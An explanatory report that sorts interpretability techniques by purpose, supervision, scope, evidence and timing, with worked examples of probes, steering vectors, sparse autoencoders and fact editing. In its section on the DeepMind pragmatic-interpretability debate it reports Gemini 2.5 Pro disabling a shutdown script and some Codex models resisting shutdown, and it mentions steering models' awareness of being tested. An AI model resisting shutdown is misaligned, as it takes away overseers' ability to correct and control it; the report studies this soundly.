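# Classifying Interpretability Techniques by Purpose, Supervision, Scope, Confidence and Timing

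## What interpretability techniques do and five ways to sort them

Interpretability techniques are methods for finding out how an AI model produces its outputs, or for using that knowledge to change the model. They exist because developers of modern AI systems choose the architecture and training procedure, but the inner workings develop during training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. The techniques' results vary widely, from a score for each word of a single sentence to a way to alter the model's behaviour while it runs.

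### What a neural network computes

Nearly all the models concerned are neural networks. A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple steps. An image enters as pixel values. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network looks up a learned vector for each one. The first layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, a basic layer computes

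$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

where $x$ is the incoming vector, $W$ the weights, $b$ a set of constant offsets and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. The entries of $h$ are the layer's activations, and they serve as the input to the next layer. The unit that produces one entry is a neuron. Language models of the usual kind, transformers, also contain attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. At the end, the model multiplies its last activation vector by one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's best guess at what comes next. Training adjusts the weights, a little at a time, until such guesses fit the data. After that the weights stay fixed, while the activations are different for every input.

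Anyone who has a model's weights could write down every multiplication it performs. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, grant that this would be a perfectly complete explanation, but it would be useless to a human reader. Their example is ResNet, an image classifier with about 50 million weights that performs around 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. They therefore separate completeness (how accurately an explanation describes the system's operation) from interpretability (whether a person can understand it), and argue that it is hard to achieve both at once.

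Even a large network might be readable piece by piece if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons do, but most respond to apparently unrelated inputs, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Attention heads have the same problem.

A widely held explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, and researchers often model it as a direction in activation space, a pattern across many neurons. The hypothesis, as stated in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is that a network has to represent M concepts with D neurons, and because M is far larger than D, the concepts must share neurons. A space with D dimensions can hold only D perpendicular directions but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Sharing works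 as long as few features are active at the same time, since otherwise they would interfere. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) states this condition explicitly. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition is a true account or only a useful one.

Even if every neuron had a clean meaning, a network could still be hard to understand, because it may learn a method that no person would use. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). People would use ordinary carrying, but the transformer learned a procedure based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only afterwards.

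### The techniques that serve as examples

**Input attribution** scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. The researcher takes one input, makes many altered copies (by deleting words, say), and records the model's output on each. The researcher then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses its coefficients as the explanation. In the paper's illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME does not need access to the model's internals, but it can still reveal flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier relied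 on words unrelated to either topic, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism group.

Integrated gradients, a second attribution method, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. The gradient at the input alone can mislead. Take a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, which suggests that x does not matter, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulate gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

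$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, as it should be. In general, the scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

A **linear probe** requires access to the model's activations. The researcher collects them at some layer for inputs with known labels, such as true and false statements, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. If the classifier does well on new examples, the information is present at that layer and easy to decode. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the method for studying what a network's layers contribute, and found that the classes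 became steadily easier to separate with depth. Work on language had used similar classifiers the year before.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary contains more directions than the layer has neurons. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions at once. After training, someone looks at the inputs that activate a direction and proposes a name for it. Researchers now often use a language model for this step. In the 2023 work on SAEs, the directions scored higher on average than single neurons on an automated measure of interpretability, which tests how well a written description of a direction or neuron predicts when it will be active.

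**Activation patching** is an experiment in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying an activation from the Italy run into the France run shifts the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation helps carry the difference between the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers repeat it over many components and keep the ones that matter to find a **circuit**, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out a particular computation.

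A **steering vector** is a direction $v$ that an operator adds to the activations $h$ while the model runs, replacing them with $h + \alpha v$. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value reverses it. Steering changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Sharkey and colleagues also list it among the ways to find out what a direction does, since the change in behaviour is a clue.

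The last example is a **model built to be interpretable**. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For simple tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening quote and its type, and a later attention head copies the type to the point where the string ends. Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers doubt that they will ever match the most capable systems.

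In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with a layer of concepts between the body of the network and its output. The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000. By the developers' own measurements, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is a much better trade-off than the OpenAI group reports, but the two projects have different goals. The Guide Labs team wants to trace each output to named concepts, and reports that the model's representations also become more disentangled as such models grow. The OpenAI group wants so few connections between neurons that a person can follow the computation itself step by step.

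### The five questions and where they come from

LIME scores and steering vectors both come under "interpretability" but have little in common, so a reader can easily credit one with the strengths of the other. This report sorts techniques by purpose, supervision, scope, confidence and timing.

1. Does the user want to explain the model or to change it?
2. Who supplies the concepts that the technique looks for?
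3. How much of the model's behaviour does the result cover?
4. How strong is the evidence that the result is true of the model?
5. When does the researcher apply the technique, after training or during it?

These distinctions are most obviously useful for choosing a method. A doctor who doubts one diagnosis needs an explanation of a single prediction. Sharkey and colleagues point out that monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour might require understanding it only on a narrow range of tasks, while formal verification (a mathematical proof about what the system will do) might require understanding it on all of them. Sorting methods also reveals gaps. A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, so researchers who had only probes could not discover a concept they did not expect. Sorting also helps readers compare claims, since two research groups can both say they have explained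 a model when one has scores for the words of a single input and the other has a circuit whose removal destroys an ability.

No published scheme seems to use all five questions together. They combine distinctions from several literatures, and the best known of these grew out of the same worry about loose claims. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the word. He divided the field's ideas into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?" and has three levels. A person might be able to step through the whole model in reasonable time, each part might have an intuitive meaning, or the training algorithm might be understood well enough to prove that it converges. Post hoc explanations address the question "what else can the model tell me?". They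 include verbal justifications, visualisations and comparisons with similar cases, and they can be useful without revealing how the model works. Lipton observed that people's explanations of their own decisions are of this kind. He also concluded from his definitions that a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Lipton said that the division between transparency and post hoc analysis was not absolute, because some post hoc analysis aims to explain the significance of a model's parameters, which is a question about transparency. Sparse autoencoders fit both categories, because researchers apply them to a trained model hoping to learn how it works. Lipton's division combines when the analysis happens with the kind of understanding it yields, and it seems better to ask about these separately.

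Explainable AI, the older and broader field concerned with making automated decisions understandable, now mostly uses "intrinsic" and "post hoc" to describe timing. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Intrinsic interpretability belongs to models that people can understand from their structure, such as decision trees, while post hoc methods are applied after training and leave the model unchanged. The question about timing comes from this distinction, but definitions still vary. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) bases the distinction on whether the model's computation runs through the interpretable parts.

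The question about coverage comes from another standard distinction in the same field, between local explanations, which concern an individual prediction, and global ones, which describe behaviour over many inputs. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar gives a global example, which is to shuffle the values of one input feature across a dataset and measure how much the model's error grows. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues stressed, features that matter globally may not matter for an individual prediction, and vice versa. The distinction may be too coarse for circuits, since a circuit for closing quotation marks covers more than one input but much less than everything the model does.

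Sharkey and colleagues list supervised versus unsupervised and causal versus correlational among earlier categorisations. Supervision concerns where the concepts come from. A researcher using a probe starts with a concept and searches the network for a match, whereas one using an SAE starts with components of the network and tries to work out what each one is for. The causal versus correlational distinction concerns evidence. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses, so its accuracy establishes only a correlation, while activation patching intervenes on the network and observes an effect. The question about evidence has to be broader than this distinction, though, because a researcher can also run a causal experiment badly or read too much into it.

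The question about purpose has the least settled origin. Its nearest source is the list of goals that Sharkey and colleagues set for the field, which includes both monitoring a system for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying its internal mechanisms. Work on modifying mechanisms is often called control, which can cause confusion because AI safety researchers also use that word for security protocols for models that their developers do not trust. Those protocols need not involve the model's internals.

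## Explaining a model versus controlling it

Researchers can use an interpretability technique to explain a model's behavior or to change it. These purposes are distinct from what the technique does to the activations, which is either to read them without affecting the computation or to write to them, changing some of the numbers before the later layers run. Linear probes often read activations to explain a model, and steering vectors often write to them to control it, but activation patching writes to them to explain it. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from a prompt about Italy into a prompt about France, so that the model gives Rome as the capital of France. The researcher uses the changed answer as evidence about what the activation does, then discards the altered run.

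Reading a model's internals can serve control in the same way. A company might run a probe on every conversation and block the reply when the probe's score for some kind of misuse is too high. The probe changes nothing inside the model, and the company may not care how the model represents misuse as long as the probe detects it reliably.

A technique's place on this axis depends on what its user would count as success. If adding a vector makes a model more polite and nobody can say why, a user who wanted a polite model has succeeded, but one trying to learn how the model represents politeness has at best a clue. The same technique can therefore fall on different sides in different projects.

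An article in ACM Queue similarly distinguishes a method's technical objective from how people use the result. In its running example, a data scientist suspects that an image model detects tennis rackets partly by the people holding them. Her team works out which parts of a picture must change for the model to stop detecting a racket. The method's technical objective is to flip the prediction, but the team wants to know whether the model relies on the player. To conclude that, the team has to assume that the parts that change most also matter most to the model, which the method does not guarantee.

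### One vector, three operations

Purposes and operations get mixed up partly because one vector can serve for both reading and writing. The simplest way to obtain such a vector is to take a difference of means. The researcher collects activations at one layer for texts that contain some concept ($H_+$) and for texts that do not ($H_-$), averages each set and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_- = \frac{1}{|H_+|}\sum_{h \in H_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H_-|}\sum_{h \in H_-} h$$

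To read with $v$, the researcher projects a new activation $h$ onto it,

$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

and compares the result with a threshold, for instance the point halfway between the projections of the two means. Steering, as before, adds a multiple of the vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$. The remaining operation removes the direction, by subtracting exactly as much of $v$ as the activation contains:

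$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Afterwards $h' \cdot v = 0$, so a probe that uses only $v$ gives every text the same score.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the class means are (2, 1) and (0, 1). Then $v$ = (2, 0). The means project to 2 and 0, so the threshold is 1. An activation of (1.8, 1) projects to 1.8, so the probe assigns it to the first class. Steering with α = −1 subtracts $v$ and gives (−0.2, 1), which projects to −0.2, so the probe assigns it to the second class. Removing the direction gives (0, 1), which equals the mean of the second class only because that mean happens to project to 0. A projection of zero is not necessarily neutral. If the means were (7, 1) and (5, 1), $v$ would be the same, but removal would still set the first coordinate to 0, far outside both classes.

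Suppose that the later layers use only the second coordinate. The probe is as accurate as before, and perfect if the classes are well separated, but steering along $v$ does nothing to the output because it doesn't change the second coordinate. Conversely, if the second coordinate is 1 for every text, no probe can use it to tell the classes apart, yet adding (0, 1) might change the output completely. So a direction can be useful for classifying texts but not for steering, or the reverse. How often this happens in real models is an empirical question.

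### Locating a fact and editing it

An early and much-discussed test concerned facts. A language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and researchers would like to know where the network stores the fact. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, gives an estimate. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with this prompt. On a normal run, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, for one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

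$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the copied activations bring the answer back completely. This is writing in order to explain.

ROME controls a model by editing the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new answer to a prompt. Its developers chose which layers to edit using causal tracing, averaged over many facts. This seems sensible, since the place where a model stores a fact should be a good place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested whether this holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J could complete correctly, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

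The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally operates on this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers that ROME's developers would not have edited, but the edits still worked.

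ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of selected layers, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much of it unexplained, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They also designed a task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to produce the correct answer from the noisy input. This task showed the clearest relationship, but tracing still added only about 3 points.

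Their suggested explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They did not test this, and they note that it would be somewhat surprising, because later layers depend heavily on getting the right input from earlier ones. They still see some use in causal tracing, which had drawn attention to the last token of the subject's name. ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models that are small by current standards.

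The result also matters for explanation, because researchers had often tested a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changed. If the same edit would have worked almost anywhere, its success at the suspected place is little evidence for the claim. Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where activations carry information, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding the best place to edit.

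### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of probes and steering vectors. It scores each method separately on detecting a concept and on steering a model towards it. The benchmark tests 500 concepts at each of two layers in two of Google's open models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. A language model helped write 144 training examples for each concept, half of which contained the concept.

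The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in a different sense. Its measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it. Another language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

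$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A zero on any rating makes the total zero, so a model that just repeats the concept's name gets no points. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The average results for the main methods were as follows.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
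| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference of means are equally good at detection, but the probe steers less than half as well. For SAEs, choosing the feature with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

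The way classifiers work may be part of the reason. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation contains the concept plus some noise, and the second contains the same noise alone. The best probe uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first and cancels the noise. But the concept moves activations only along (1, 0), the direction that a difference of means recovers. Steering along (1, −1) also disturbs the second coordinate, which the network may use for something else. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the general point about SAEs, citing work on brain imaging. They expect the part of an SAE that detects a feature to represent it less cleanly than the part that writes the feature back.

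AxBench has its own weaknesses. A classifier that only counted the words in each text, with no access to the model, scored 0.914 on detection, so a score above 0.9 is weak evidence that a method reveals anything about the model. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE features, which Wu and colleagues admit often concern individual words and miss more abstract ideas. They accept that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor results. The comparison with prompting is fair if the goal is only to control a model's output, but it is a little unfair as a test of what the model represents, since developers train these models to follow prompts.

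A different explanation for the SAE results is that researchers were choosing the wrong features. They usually select a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which is a way of reading. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. For each feature they first find the 20 tokens that its direction favours most, by comparing the direction with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure

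$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

They sampled 100 features from every layer of the same two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features in any layer scored high on both. One early feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it had no useful effect. At high strength, the model started repeating "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A later feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model produce a coherent sentence about a girl with messy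 hair.

Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled how often the model produced the favoured tokens, but the gain is less impressive because the filter and the test use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a more independent test. With the strictest filter, SAE steering on the larger model scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, around three times what Wu and colleagues had reported. But Arad and colleagues got higher scores than Wu and colleagues even without a filter (0.293 and 0.387), perhaps because they sampled different instructions. Compared with these unfiltered scores, the filtered scores were about 1.9 times as high at layer 20 and 1.2 times as high at layer 31. The filtered averages also exclude every feature that failed the filter, so the improvement does not help a user whose concept belongs to one of those features.

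Jørgensen and Hansen matched SAE features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by checking whether a feature was active often in posts with the tag and seldom in the rest. On several of the forums, the best-matched features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still not as well as prompting. Their procedure included a filter on output scores, but removing it made little difference. They were surprised that features chosen only for how well they matched a tag were also good for steering. The gain is not all due to better features, because they also gave each feature its own steering strength, and their simpler labels improved the results of prompting too. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports, from experiments with several steering methods and tasks, that taking the features most correlated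 with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Both findings can be true, since correlation seems to be a decent way to find features that work but a poor way to pick the best of them.

Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend their own method for products. They regard feature steering as a controlled way of damaging the model. They value it for explanation, because it tests a feature's label. If amplifying a feature makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" is probably not just the result of a quirk in the dataset.

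### Prediction as a separate purpose

*State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* (Geiger, 2024) divides what interpretability might offer into prediction, control and understanding, which adds prediction to the choice between explaining and controlling. The standard tool for prediction is a probe, which might identify the language of a text or, more usefully for safety, what the model is about to do. An arbitrarily powerful probe measures how much information about a concept the activation contains. Strictly speaking, the misuse alarm described earlier is an example of prediction, because the probe only makes a prediction and the rule that blocks the reply provides the control.

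Geiger was sceptical of steering as a way to control models. Prompting and fine-tuning are strong and easy to use, and in October 2024 he had not seen a setting where steering was clearly better. He suggested that it might be better when a prompt is crowded with instructions, because steering could take over some of them.

Geiger's definition of understanding a network is demanding because researchers must state an algorithm and show that the network carries it out. His example is a network that adds three numbers and is hypothesized to compute x + y first, then add z. Given 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, the intermediate sum is 9. Replacing the intermediate sum in the first calculation with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activation that represents the intermediate sum from the second run into the first should therefore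 make the network output 12 as well.

A single success would not prove the hypothesis, because a network that adds y and z first could give the same result. Copying that network's intermediate sum from the second run gives 1 + 11, which is also 12. If the second set of numbers is 4, 5 and 7, the two hypotheses predict 12 and 13, so the experiment can distinguish them. Geiger therefore asks for many such interventions. He and his collaborators have also developed distributed alignment search, a method that keeps the network's weights fixed and learns which part of an activation corresponds to a variable in the algorithm.

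This standard is much higher than any in AxBench. Researchers can build a steering vector that makes a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, or train an accurate probe, without having a hypothesis about how the model decides what to mention.

### The dispute over what to aim for

If control and prediction do not need this kind of understanding, researchers have to decide how much effort to spend on it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer neural networks. The team now picks problems that it thinks matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals researchers cannot yet test directly. Its scope covers any work that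 aims at understanding or uses a model's internals. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it stopped recognising tests is included because it uses the model's internals, but the team describes it as control rather than interpretability in the strict sense.

The team made the change partly out of disappointment, having judged that near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach. SAEs reconstruct activations with an error that shows no sign of going away. Networks partly compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. And most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, in which models reason at length and use tools over many steps.

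Another reason was that the old measures of progress had not been informative. The team spent much of 2024 trying to get SAEs to produce more accurate reconstructions from fewer active features. It could improve these measures, but could not tell what a given error implied about the method's usefulness. Practical tasks were more informative. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that SAEs were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but did worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five.

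The pragmatic approach can produce explanations too, sometimes without examining a model's internals. The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, when asked to work through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

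The case for full reverse engineering rests partly on the assurance that only a complete account of a model could give. Nanda describes the old hope as taking a model apart so thoroughly that one could be sure it contained no deception. He considers this too narrow a goal for the field, but no amount of successful steering would give that assurance. Geiger is more hopeful about full reverse engineering. People who study brains or the weather can rarely intervene on them, while researchers can stop a neural network at any point, change any number and run it again. He thinks this makes neural networks the first real opportunity to reverse-engineer such a complex system level by level. He also wants researchers to commit to criteria for success in advance, which is close to what the DeepMind team asks for.

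A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that open-ended curiosity drives the most important scientific work, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for. Asking for a path to impact within ten years would filter out such work. The team concedes that this might be right and that its members disagree about it. But it thinks researchers already favour curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, so an additional researcher will probably do more good on a practical problem. That is hard to check, and the team admits it is unsure how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is.

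In 2026 a critic raised a more specific objection. Work on a model's internals can aim to teach people something about the model or to improve some measured behaviour, and either can happen without the other. The critic argued that under the pragmatic approach, researchers who study internals have to compete with methods such as prompting, which take less work. Only the projects that improve the metric continue, and researchers soon stop checking separately whether those projects taught anyone anything. AxBench shows how this could happen. Prompting wins easily when methods are ranked by steering alone, although a successful prompt reveals almost nothing about how the model represents the concept. The critic's own example was a tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The tool may be useful, but its users cannot trace which part of an activation led to which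 part of the description, and it can describe reasoning that the activations do not contain.

The DeepMind post predates this objection but contains a reply to it. When the goal is understanding, the proxy task can be to derive a falsifiable prediction from an explanation and test it, so it does not have to be a safety metric. For example, if a single direction in activation space is responsible for a model's refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful requests. In another project, researchers compared a reasoning model with its base model and noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model reconsiders an earlier step. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do it. To test this, they let the base model write, used the reasoning model only to signal when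 to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

This largely answers the complaint about unfair competition. The post treats comparison with simpler methods as essential for projects that contribute a method, while projects that contribute understanding mainly need to make non-trivial predictions that come true. The backtracking experiment was meant to test an idea about what training had added, so it did not have to outperform prompting.

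Some predictions test an explanation much better than others, though. A correct prediction supports an explanation only if rival explanations predict something else. For example, if a model stores a fact in a particular layer, we would expect editing that layer to change the model's answer. But Hase and colleagues found that such edits also work at layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact is stored there. Similarly, in the addition example, an output of 12 fits two different algorithms. The pragmatic approach can therefore measure understanding only when researchers choose predictions that distinguish an explanation from its rivals.

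The worry about which projects survive is harder to dismiss. The DeepMind team counts an insight as a contribution in its own right only if it is relevant to safety, and expects most useful contributions to be methods. Not all groups that share much of its outlook work this way. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which the post calls unusually successful at exploratory work, uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of relying on them earlier. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and continued for a month or two without a definite goal. The researchers eventually found a direction in activation space that seemed to correspond to the character. Only then could they test whether holding the model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to manipulate without making it less capable.

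## How much supervision a technique uses

Supervision is the information people give a technique about what it should find. A probe for sarcasm needs someone to supply the concept, while an SAE produces candidate concepts without being given any. People usually label techniques "supervised" or "unsupervised", but many fall in between, and even an unsupervised technique depends on choices people make before or after training.

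### Labels, contrasts and consistency

A linear probe needs the most supervision, because every training text must have a label, $y_i = 1$ if the concept is present and $y_i = 0$ if it isn't. The probe turns each activation $h_i$ into a probability,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the logistic loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

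When the label is 1, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. The examples without the concept matter as much as the examples with it. If all the sarcastic sentences come from tweets and all the others from news reports, a probe that detects tweets achieves the same low loss as one that detects sarcasm.

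A difference of means needs only two contrasting sets of texts, which researchers can often write themselves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) wanted to steer Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from suspecting that it was being tested. Nobody can label transcripts by what a model suspects, so they used the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. The subtraction keeps every difference between the two prompts, however, so if the prompt about testing is also more formal, the resulting vector will contain some formality.

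Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaced labels with a rule of logic. The researcher takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Exactly one of the two versions is true, but the researcher doesn't say which. A probe assigns them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

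The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

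This takes less supervision than a probe, but it still needs some. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so someone has to find out which end of the scale means "true". The rule also fits properties other than truth. For example, a particular politician might agree with exactly one version of the statement in each pair, and the loss does not favor truth over the politician's opinion.

### What a sparsity penalty assumes

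A sparse autoencoder gets no labels, no pairs and no logical rule. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) writes out the simplest version. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the columns of $W_d$ are the directions in the dictionary. Training minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features:

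$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The L1 norm $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature activations. Researchers would ideally penalise the number of active features, called L0, but this count changes in jumps, so it gives ordinary training no gradient. Researchers usually keep the feature directions at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

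Sparsity is an assumption about the model. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its activation for some text is (1, 1). A dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs this exactly by using each direction once, with an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the dictionary also contains the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation exactly with √2 times that direction alone, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The diagonal is also sparser when measured by the number of active features, since it uses one instead of two.

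Suppose the first neuron represents France, the second represents law, and the text is about French law. The description with two features is right if later layers use the neurons separately, but the single feature is a better description if later layers respond only to the combination. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the activations at this layer. An SAE could therefore find a "French law" feature even when later layers use France and law separately.

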